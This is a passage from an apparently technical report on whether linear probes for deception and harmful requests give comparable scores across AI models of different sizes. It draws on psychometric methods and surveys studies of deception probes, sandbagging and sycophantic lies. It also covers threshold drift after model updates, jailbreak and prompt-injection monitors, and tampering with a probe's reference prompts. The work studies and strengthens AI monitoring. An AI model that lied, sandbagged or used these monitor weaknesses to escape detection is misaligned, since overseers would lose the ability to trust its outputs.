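Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probe accuracy rose steeply with model size. They had Qwen 2.5 models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as moral disputes and marketing, and trained probes on the last token of each argument. Accuracy was at chance for the 1.5B model, 70–80% for models of 7B and larger, and above 90% for a 7B version trained to reason.

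*Rift* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Probes trained on lies about one domain had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about the others, in all six combinations. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned to recognise it.

| Test | Small model | Result | What could reveal the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chance accuracy | Whether the argued answer is wrong |
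| *Rift* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | AUROC 1.000 | The template of the lie |
| Kumar, factual questions | Gemma 3 1B | AUROC 0.999 | The instruction to lie |
| Five-model test, sandbagging | Llama-3.2-1B | AUROC 0.99–1.00 | The subject of the question |

Probes on the small models look perfect where a simple cue reveals the label. In Boxo and colleagues' test, both kinds of response are persuasive essays, so the probe has fewer cues to use unless the model knows the right answer, which a 1.5B model often won't. The rise in accuracy with model size in that test may partly reflect knowledge of the subject.

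Small models were also worse at writing the deceptive arguments. A check classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14B model's. If these are shares of the responses that were meant to be deceptive, and no failures were filtered out, a perfect probe would score 0.5 + 0.665 × 0.5 = 0.83 on the 1.5B model and 0.90 on the 14B model, by the label-error formula given earlier. Poor compliance can explain some of the gap, but it can't reduce a good probe's score to chance.

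Boxo and colleagues also counted directions. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and continued until accuracy reached chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3B model and nearly 100 for the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model. Every round used the same labels for the same arguments, so the count measures how many times a probe can recover one distinction, not how many kinds of deception a model has. The count should also depend on the width of the model and the accuracy of the first probe.

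### The influence of the training instruction

The choice of training instruction explained about 71% of the variation in AUROC in both the 9B and 70B models that Natarajan and colleagues studied. This similarity is limited evidence of a common structure, because the instructions could rank differently in each model. If three instructions gave AUROCs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in one model and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the other, the instruction would explain the same share of variance in each, even though the best instruction in one would be the worst in the other. A configural comparison needs the correlations between the probes in both models, but Natarajan and colleagues report them only for the 9B model.

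Those correlations suggest that the probes share a component but also specialise to some extent. For each of 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery, the researchers wrote a training instruction and matching test scenarios. In 8 of the 16 cases, the probe for that kind ranked among the top three on its own scenarios, compared with about three cases expected by chance. However, many of the probes did well on several of the sets of scenarios.

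On the original ten datasets, choosing the best probe for each one after seeing the results raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The best single probe for all ten reached only 0.721.

In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The basic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to truth-telling where the role calls for a lie. If so, training on the basic instruction pair produces a probe that partly detects disobedience.

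### Several constructs, or surface cues?

Poor transfer has two plausible explanations. Lying on instruction, flattering a user and hiding an ability may be different properties inside a model, just as sadness and poor sleep may be in a person. Or all three may share one property that the probes largely miss because they rely on topic, format or instruction.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers some evidence that instructed and uninstructed deception are partly separate properties. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. Probes trained on uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on uninstructed deception,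 so the two settings share something general. But the finer distinctions don't carry over. A classifier trained to tell fabrication from omission under instruction recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications.

Sycophantic lies are the best candidate for a separate construct. Ying and colleagues matched each lie with an honest response to the same question and user biography, and the model agreed with the user in both cases. A probe therefore can't separate the two by detecting agreement, yet one trained on these lies still exceeds 0.95. However, models produced these lies more often when they were unsure of the answer, so some of the lies may not contradict a firm belief. Keeping only confident answers gave similar results, which weakens this objection.

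Ying and colleagues also showed that one probe trained on all the domains together works well on all of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain miss it. This doesn't show that deception is one construct. A hospital could train a single classifier to detect illness by adding up signs of flu, diabetes and broken bones, and it would work on all three. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may similarly be a sum of specific ones. Pushing Llama-8B's activations along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced it.

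A better test is to leave some kinds of deception out of training. Hopkins and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 models trained to report their own lies. The AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, and adding more varied lies did not improve it. Training on lies in which the model denied being able to draw with text characters transferred well to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

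Removing unhelpful directions can also restore transfer without adding new kinds of deception to the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B, when limited to the right few principal components, transferred almost as well as probes trained on the target dataset. Having a language model choose the components by reading example texts closed 78% of the gap for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. The directions the original probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode features of the training texts.

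The most direct evidence for surface cues comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer the same factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count the persona's false answers as lies because the same model consistently answers otherwise as the assistant, though by the stricter definitions discussed earlier, many of these answers are only role-play.

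The researchers first had the model read each answer after the prompt that produced it, and then both answers after the persona prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, a model asked to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Formatting test |
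| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The proposed design includes the instruction-pair and follow-up probes, which appear to work well only when the prompt reveals the answer. If both respond to disobedience, researchers could mistake an obedience factor for an honesty factor in the factor analysis.

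The new probe is also linear. Its training data include questions where the model is told to answer wrongly, each with a right and a wrong answer labelled by correctness, so the probe can't treat obedience as truth. Its perfect score on the formatting test is no surprise, but its 0.976 on the personas is impressive because they were not in its training data.

Obedience doesn't explain all of these results. The third probe in the table fails the formatting test as badly as the others but does well with the persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe is nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones but has an AUROC of 0.171 with the persona prompt.

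I think surface cues account for most of the transfer failures, because changing the training data or removing directions fixes so many of them. Sycophantic lies may still be a separate construct. We can't tell from existing datasets, because each kind of deception usually comes in its own format. An experiment could separate the effect of format from that of the kind of deception by producing every kind in every format, for instance false statements, omissions and sandbagging, each in both free dialogue and multiple choice. Honest and deceptive responses would need the same instructions and topics.

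| Transfer | If the kinds are separate constructs | If the probes read format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind, new format | Works | Fails |
| New kind, same format | Fails | Works |

If deception is one construct and the probes measure it, both transfers should work. Running the experiment on a 4B and a 27B model, each generating its own responses, would show whether the same transfers succeed at both sizes. If the kinds of deception are separate, each needs its own set of detectors and its own comparison between the models, because a single deception score would mix them, possibly in different proportions in each model.

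## Does the same score mean the same thing in both models?

Even when a probe responds to deception in both models, its scores may be on different scales. Metric invariance fails if the loadings differ, and scalar invariance fails if the intercepts do. Neither failure shows up in the AUROC.

### Two failures with the same AUROC

Suppose a probe gives honest responses from a small model an average score of 0 and deceptive ones an average of 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer sets the threshold at 2.33, the probe flags 1% of honest responses and 75% of deceptive ones. If 10% of responses are deceptive, it flags 8.4% of all responses.

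A large model could be exactly as deceptive but have scores that are all 0.8 higher. At the same threshold, the probe would flag 15% of its responses, so anyone who compared the flagged shares would conclude that the large model deceives almost twice as often. Comparing average scores would be even more misleading, because the average is 0.3 in the small model and 1.1 in the large one, and on the small model's scale 1.1 would mean that 37% of responses are deceptive.

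In another equally deceptive large model, the loading and the noise are both half as large. Deceptive responses average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the probe misses nearly all of them.

| | Small model | Large model, scores shifted | Large model, scores halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, honest | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average score, deceptive | 3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
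| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Honest responses flagged | 1.0% | 6.3% | almost none |
| Deceptive responses flagged | 75% | 93% | 5% |
| All responses flagged | 8.4% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The AUROC is the same in every column because adding 0.8 to every score or halving every score doesn't change which of two responses scores higher.

The halved scores would also mislead a researcher who compares average scores without setting a threshold. Suppose pressure raises each model's share of deceptive responses by 20 percentage points. The average score rises by 0.6 in the small model and in the shifted one, but by only 0.3 in the model with halved scores, so that model seems to react half as strongly to pressure. The shift doesn't affect this comparison because it cancels out when the researcher subtracts the average score without pressure from the average score with it.

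If the loading halved while the noise stayed the same, the AUROC would fall to 0.86, but milder lies could lower it just as much.

### Frozen probes on successor models

A frozen probe is useful for studying changes in the scale of scores between models because its weights and offset stay the same and so can't cause them. As the first section described, Tsatsos applied probes for harmful requests to the chat and reasoning models derived from four base models. The reasoning models were distilled, which here means they were trained further on about 800,000 examples curated with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training data came from XSTest, a benchmark in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to kill a Python process.

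For each model, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones. The resulting "safety direction" differed from the base model's by 31° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation. Yet the AUROC hardly changed on XSTest and changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes were not trained on.

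Near its maximum, the AUROC barely moves even when the two classes draw noticeably closer together. Tsatsos therefore converted each AUROC into a separation d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes in standard deviations. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width,

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. The share of separation kept is the frozen probe's d′ on the successor divided by the d′ of a new probe trained on that successor. On the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen probe had an average AUROC of 0.875 and the new one 0.881. These give separations of 1.63 and 1.67, and a share of about 97%. Tsatsos computed the share for each of eight test sets and averaged the results, which gives 98%. The other three distilled models kept 88%, 92% and 95%.

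If rotation were the only cause of the lost separation, and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, the frozen probes would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, or 82% to 86%. They kept somewhat more, likely because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. But the uncertainty for each model is 11 to 19 percentage points, and in the chat models the share kept was not consistently above the cosine.

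For metric invariance, the more relevant comparison is between the same frozen probe's results on the base model and on its distilled successor. The average AUROCs on XSTest imply that the separation (d′) in the distilled models was 95% to 106% of that in the base models, so the loading stayed about the same relative to the noise. The loading itself may still have changed, because halving both it and the noise would leave d′ unchanged.

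The intercept did move in at least one model. At a threshold of zero, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models, compared with the 29% to 42% mentioned earlier for the base models. A wider spread of scores could explain a small rise, but not one from at most 42% to 68%, because stretching scores around their median can't move the median across the threshold. The scores in the model with the 68% rate must therefore have moved up.

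### Frozen thresholds after an update

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such changes at a stricter threshold. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests and set each threshold so that its probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version and kept both the probe and the threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

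The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of the 18 probes needed replacing by the AUROC-based criteria of an existing benchmark for outdated probes. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
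| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

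In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average of ratios over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) If 10% of a service's prompts were harmful, this probe would flag 4.9% of all prompts before the update and 21.5% after it, even if users sent the same prompts.

This is close to a direct test of scalar invariance. Both models read the same prompts, and whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it, so the two groups are equal on the construct by design. A deception probe can't be tested this cleanly, because whether a response is deceptive depends partly on the model that wrote it.

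Shire and Kim also checked whether a simple change of scale could account for the new false-positive rates. They gave each benign prompt a predicted new score

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

where s is the old score, μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. For the nine updates in the second half of the study, they tested several layers of each model, or 63 cases in all. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them. With the change in the average alone, the figure was 73%. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, the figures were 77% and 41%.

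Changes in average and spread compound at a strict threshold. In the worked example, raising the honest scores by 0.5 would increase false positives from 1% to 3.4%, widening their spread by 30% would increase them to 3.7%, and doing both would increase them to 8%. Benign scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the wider spread comes from larger errors or, if benign prompts differ in how harmful they are, from a larger loading.

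The average moves because the activations of benign prompts move. If their average shifts by a vector d, the average score changes by

w·d = |w| |d| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the probe's weights. Even a shift almost perpendicular to the weights can matter if it is long enough. Shire and Kim gave Mistral-7B 25 steps of further training on safety examples from a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and separately on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At layer 12, the cosines were 0.041 and −0.001. With lengths of 51 and 29 (after dividing each activation by its standard deviation), the shifts along the probe's direction were 2.1 for the safety data and about −0.04 for the general data. In the worst layer, safety training raised the false-positive rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general training. Each figure comes from a single training run.

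General measures of similarity between models predict such changes poorly. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer on a common measure of activation similarity, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Tsatsos similarly found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUROC.

The results also depend on how the probe reads a prompt. The changes were largest in comparisons that start from a base model, but in nearly all of those, Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text without the usual chat formatting. In the later comparisons between chat models, they averaged activations over the user's message. When they instead read only the last token of the formatted prompt and reselected the layer, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat at least halved the false-positive rate instead of doubling it. Any claim that one model has higher harmfulness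 scores than another should therefore specify which tokens and layer the scores come from.

### What follows for models of different sizes

Both studies pair models of the same size, because a frozen probe needs activations of the same width. Shire and Kim left out the update from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. The models in each pair differ mainly in training, so comparing them can't show whether size moves the intercept, or in which direction.

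These results show that a change in training can be enough to change the false-positive rate. Small and large models from one family usually differ in training too, because developers vary the data, the number of steps and the safety training. If two models of the same size that share most of their training can differ in false-positive rate by a factor of 15, we can't assume that a 4B and a 27B model have equal intercepts, and we need to check each time. The difference isn't always large, since several late training steps left the rate within about 20% of its earlier value.

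Safety training could produce a trend that looks like an effect of model size. In every comparison between a base model and its chat version, the chat version had a higher false-positive rate. If a developer gave its larger models more safety training, the same benign requests might therefore score as more harmful in those models. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Researchers usually retrain the probe when they compare models of different sizes, which adds another source of difference. The unit of the scores depends on how cleanly the training examples separate, as described earlier, and also on the penalty that most software puts on large weights. Unless the researcher standardises the activations first, the same penalty affects families such as Llama and Gemma differently, because their activations have very different variances. Two retrained probes could therefore differ in loading and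 intercept even if both models represented deception in the same way.

### How thresholds vary within one model

Thresholds are hard to set even for one probe on one model. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detection rates of 95–99% for their deception probe, assuming a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat responses. *Did you lie?* reports that the released code sets this threshold differently from the method in their paper. The method uses the 99th percentile of the responses' average scores, but the code pools the tokens of all the responses and uses the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

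Individual tokens vary more than averages, so using them should normally raise the threshold. It may have fallen here because the highest-scoring chat responses were short. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses have five tokens each and score about 3, while the rest have 200 tokens each and score about 0. The short responses make up 2% of the responses but only 0.05% of the tokens, so pooling the tokens gives a threshold near 0, although the correct threshold is near 3.

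The probe in another reproduction, mentioned in the first section, caught 86.7% of deceptive responses on this test. Studies of essentially the same probe and model have therefore reported three detection rates between 73% and 96%. A reader could easily mistake a gap of that size between a small and a large model for an effect of scale.

A threshold can also fail when only the prompts change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. Across four chat models, the same threshold flagged 12% to 20% of benign prompts in one collection from real users and 15% to 26% in another. Sampling error in the 200 prompts can't explain this, since it would rarely take the rate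 above 9%. Part of the gap probably arose because the probe's training data included other Dolly prompts, which would lower Dolly's scores and hence the threshold.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold using real user prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 3% and about 5%, but average detection over 12 kinds of jailbreak dropped from 77–95% to 40–71%. The same detector on the same model may therefore look excellent with a threshold set on curated prompts but mediocre with one set on real prompts.

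Detection can be very sensitive to the threshold when many prompts have similar scores. Another detector in the same study compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of one kind of jailbreak at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. These prompts share the same underlying request, so a slight shift in scale can move them all across the threshold at once. If a test set is built from one template, a tiny difference in intercept could therefore make two models look completely different.

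Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem in an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent used tools whose output sometimes contained an attacker's instructions, and monitors had to predict whether it would follow them. Gao ran each test case ten times and counted a false alarm if a monitor flagged any of the safe runs. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to at most 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases. For the monitor based only on activations, a rate that high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

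The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit in which researchers count alarms. If each of ten safe runs has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Models of different sizes may take different numbers of steps to finish a task, and the probe would then raise more false alarms per task on the model that takes more steps, even if its false-positive rate per step were the same on both.

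### Standardising scores

Researchers can try to put two models' scores on one scale by standardising them, resetting the threshold or fitting a calibration curve. Standardised scores depend on which responses researchers use to calculate the average and standard deviation.

If they come from all of a model's responses, every model has an average score of 0, so nobody can use the averages to compare how deceptive the models are. This can also make an unchanged probe seem to have a different loading and intercept, as in the earlier example of two models that lie 10% and 50% of the time.

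Ordinary chat is a better reference. In the worked example, subtracting the honest average removes the shift of 0.8, and dividing by the honest standard deviation restores the halved scores to their original size. But if the loading had halved while the noise stayed the same, the honest scores would look normal and standardising would not correct the halved loading. This method can also hide real deception in ordinary chat. If the large model lied in 5% of its ordinary chats and the small one in none, the large model's average score would be 0.15 higher, and standardising would remove the difference.

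Recomputing activation statistics on mismatched prompts can be worse than leaving them unchanged. Shire and Kim recomputed the average and standard deviation of each activation on the updated model. When they used the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate returned to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. When they used simulated traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate reached about 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. Using the simulated traffic was worse than not recomputing in eight of nine comparisons.

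In the worked example, a probe standardised on equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses has its centre halfway between the two groups, at 1.5. If the researcher recomputes the centre from honest responses alone, the average honest score moves from 0 to 1.5. At the old threshold of 2.33, the probe then flags 20% of honest responses, even if the standard deviation stays the same.

### Resetting the threshold

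Instead of rescaling the scores, a developer can run a fixed set of benign prompts through each model and choose a separate threshold for each. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine comparisons of the first half of the study, and the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. (In relative terms, this means between 0.98% and 1.02% of benign prompts.)

With the original threshold, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts on the Mistral base model and 79% on the chat model. With the reset threshold, it caught 35% on the chat model, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the scale of the scores.

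Equal false-positive rates still don't make flagged shares comparable. If the large model in the worked example had half the loading and the same noise, a threshold of 2.33 would flag 1% of honest responses, as intended, but only 20% of deceptive ones. It would flag 2.9% of all responses, compared with 8.4% in the small model, so the large model would look much less deceptive even though both deceive in 10% of responses. Resetting the threshold can also hide real deception in the reference responses, as standardising on ordinary chat can, because more deception there raises the threshold.

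The reference prompts need to resemble the prompts on which the developer will use the threshold. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which resetting restored the false-positive rate only when the benign prompts came from the population used to set the original threshold. There must also be enough of them. Gao gives the minimum number m for setting a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below α with confidence 1 − δ:

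m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The chance that all m independent benign responses fall below the top α of scores is (1 − α)ᵐ, which must not exceed δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 5% threshold needs at least 59 responses and a 1% threshold needs at least 299.

Unlabelled traffic is a risky reference. Shire and Kim recorded what share of the traffic scored above the old threshold, then chose a new threshold that flagged the same share. This worked while the proportion of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5%, detection fell to 21–23% on one dataset and about 32% on the other, because the method adjusted for the additional harmful prompts as if the scores had changed scale. Applied to a small and a large model, the same method would make the flagged shares equal even if one model were more deceptive than the other.

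Even a stored reference set needs protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the threshold rose above every benign prompt's score, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

### Fitting a calibration curve

A calibration curve turns a score into a quantity with the same meaning in every model. One version, a method by Berlin that Shire and Kim cite, needs only benign responses. It refits the false-positive rate at every threshold whenever the detector changes. A score can then stand for, say, the level that 0.5% of benign inputs exceed. This works even if the distribution changes shape, but otherwise it has the same weaknesses as resetting a single threshold.

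The other version needs labelled responses and converts a score into the probability that a response is deceptive. If the calibration set has equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, the log-odds of deception in the worked example are 3s − 4.5 in the small model, 3s − 6.9 in the shifted one and 6s − 4.5 in the one with halved scores. A response that scores 2.33 in the small model would score 3.13 in the shifted one and 1.165 in the one with halved scores. All three formulas give it a 92% probability of being deceptive, so the method has corrected for the differences in both loading and intercept.

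However, the curve depends on how deceptive the labelled lies are. Suppose the probe works identically in both models, but the large model's lies are 1.5 times as deceptive, with an average score of 4.5. The curve for the large model is then 4.5s − 10.1, and a score of 2.33 becomes a probability of 59%. Two equally deceptive responses, one from each model, now get different probabilities even though the probe gave them the same score. Typical lies in both models get probabilities close to 1, which hides most of the real difference in how deceptive they are. Differences between the two calibration sets in label errors or in the share of lies also distort the curves.

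Shire and Kim describe another concurrent study, which shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can give accurate probabilities after every update. Without labels, a higher intercept can look exactly like a real difference, as it can in questionnaires.

| Method | What it corrects | What it misses | Real difference it may hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standardise on all responses | Intercept and unit, if both models are equally deceptive | Any change of scale, if they are not | How deceptive the models are on average |
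| Standardise on ordinary chat | Intercept, and a loading that changes in step with the noise | A loading that changes alone | Deception in ordinary chat |
| Reset the threshold on ordinary chat | The effect of intercept and noise on false positives | The effect of a changed loading on detection | Deception in ordinary chat |
| Fit a curve to labelled responses | Intercept and loading, if lies are equally deceptive | Errors in the labels | How deceptive a typical lie is |

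A developer comparing how often a 4B and a 27B model deceive could reasonably reset both thresholds on the same ordinary chat prompts, then measure what share of each model's labelled lies the probe catches. If it caught 75% of lies in one model and 20% in the other, the same share of flagged responses would mean very different amounts of deception. The labelled lies would also have to resemble the lies the developer hopes to count.

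## Which kinds of prompt or response are scored differently in the two models?

A probe's scores can be comparable across two models on most prompts but not on one kind. Suppose frightening words raise the scores of a probe for harmful requests more in a large model than in a small one. The probe's overall false-positive rate might be almost the same in both models, but it would flag questions about how to kill a frozen program much more often in the large one. Psychometricians look for such exceptions, mostly in exam questions, by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Educational Testing Service, 2003) describes DIF as a difference in performance between people from different groups who have about the same knowledge and skill.

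### DIF and impact

DIF compares groups at equal skill, which distinguishes it from impact, a real difference between the groups on the construct. In the data on harmful requests that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 48 closed models gave fully safe responses to 78% of requests on average, and 33 open-weight models to 51%. When they matched models on overall tendency to refuse, none of the 398 requests showed DIF between the two groups after a correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, 41 requests would be flagged, where about 20 would be expected by chance. The gap therefore looks like impact, although some DIF may be hidden in it.

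When this test is applied to probes in the response layout, the probe is the item and its flag is the answer. The other detectors are used to estimate each prompt or response's level on the construct. Running the test separately on each kind of prompt then shows for which kinds the probe behaves differently in the two models.

DIF is uniform if the odds of a flag differ between the models by the same factor at every level of the construct, and non-uniform if the factor changes with the level. These roughly correspond to a difference in intercept and a difference in loading. The match isn't exact, because flags also depend on noise. If a probe's errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a flag is

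P(flag) = Φ((τ + λη − c) / σ)

where c is the threshold. Doubling the noise σ flattens this curve exactly as much as halving the loading λ does, so non-uniform DIF in flags may come from either. A researcher who has the raw scores can tell them apart.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts prompts into groups, or strata, with the same matching score, compares the two models within each stratum, and pools the results. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, trace its use for DIF to Holland and Thayer (1988). The pooled odds ratio is

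α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

In stratum k, the probe flags Aₖ prompts in the small model and leaves Bₖ unflagged. In the large model, it flags Cₖ and leaves Dₖ unflagged. Nₖ is the sum of these four counts. If α is 1, prompts with equal matching scores have the same odds of being flagged in both models.

ETS converts α to its own "delta" scale:

D = −2.35 ln α

With the small model as the reference group, a positive D means that the probe flags more in the large one. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the size classes:

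| Class | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| A, negligible | D is between −1 and 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | D is at least 1 in size and significantly different from 0, but does not qualify for C |
| C, large | D is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 in size |

The odds differ by a factor of about 1.5 when D is 1, and about 1.9 when D is 1.5.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects 800 harmless prompts with alarming wording and gives a random half to each model. A probe for harmful requests and four other detectors score every prompt. Each prompt's matching score is the number of the other four detectors that flag it.

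| Other detectors flagging | Small model: flagged / not flagged | Large model: flagged / not flagged | Share flagged, small and large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 / 228 | 20 / 180 | 5%, 10% |
| 1 | 24 / 96 | 42 / 78 | 20%, 35% |
| 2 or more | 20 / 20 | 52 / 28 | 50%, 65% |
| All prompts | 56 / 344 | 114 / 286 | 14%, 28.5% |

The numerator is 12 × 180/440 + 24 × 78/240 + 20 × 28/120 = 17.4, and the denominator is 228 × 20/440 + 96 × 42/240 + 20 × 52/120 = 35.8. This gives α = 0.485, so the odds of a flag are about 2.1 times as high in the large model as in the small one after matching on the other detectors. D is 1.70, with a standard error of 0.47.

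The verdict is class B. D is well above 0 and larger than 1.5, but it would have to reach about 1.78 to be significantly greater than 1 at the 5% level. The same percentages with twice as many prompts would give class C.

The researcher also needs the result for ordinary prompts before attributing the difference to the alarming wording. If D were 1.7 on those too, the probe's scores would be higher in the large model for both kinds of prompt, and resetting the threshold might be enough. A D near 0 on ordinary prompts would suggest that the wording causes the difference.

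The example also shows that matching can hide part of a problem. If the probe had flagged the large model's prompts at the small model's rate in each stratum, it would have flagged 18.5% of them. So 4.5 points of the 14.5-point gap between the models come from the large model having more prompts in the higher strata. That would normally count as impact. But the researcher assigned the prompts at random, so the two models' prompts are equally harmful on average, and the difference in strata is too big to be chance. Some of the other detectors must therefore also react more to alarming wording in the large model.

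### Logistic regression and item curves

The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose each of two strata has 100 prompts per model. In the first stratum, the probe flags 10% of prompts in the small model and 20% in the large one. In the second, it flags 60% in the small model and 50% in the large one. The two differences cancel, and α is exactly 1.

Logistic regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers proposed for DIF in 1990, can detect this pattern. It fits

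ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where p is the chance of a flag, S is the matching score, and G is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one. This is the label regression from the proposed design with a matching score in place of the label. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero β₂ means uniform DIF. A nonzero β₃ means non-uniform DIF. In the example with three strata, the log odds of a flag are higher in the large model by 0.75, 0.77 and 0.62, so the DIF is close to uniform.

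Adding a term that multiplies the kind of prompt by G would test in one step whether the gap between the models is larger for alarming prompts than for ordinary ones.

The third method compares item curves from item response theory, which models the chance of each answer as a function of a latent variable. In the notation that Wallin and Huang use, the curve for item j in group g is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (aⱼ + γⱼg)θ + dⱼ + δⱼg

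Here θ is the latent variable, and a and d are the slope and intercept in the reference group. δ and γ are the other group's differences from a and d. The item has no DIF if both differences are zero. To test this, a researcher fits the model with shared curves and again with separate ones, then checks whether the separate curves fit significantly better.

The curves also show where DIF has the most effect on flags. Suppose a is 1.5 in both models and d is −3 in the small one and −2.25 in the large one. This is uniform DIF, because the gap in log odds is the same at every θ. At θ = −1, the chance of a flag is 1% in the small model and 2% in the large one, but at θ = 2 it is 50% in the small model and 68% in the large one. A developer would notice the difference mainly on borderline prompts.

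### What if the matching score is wrong?

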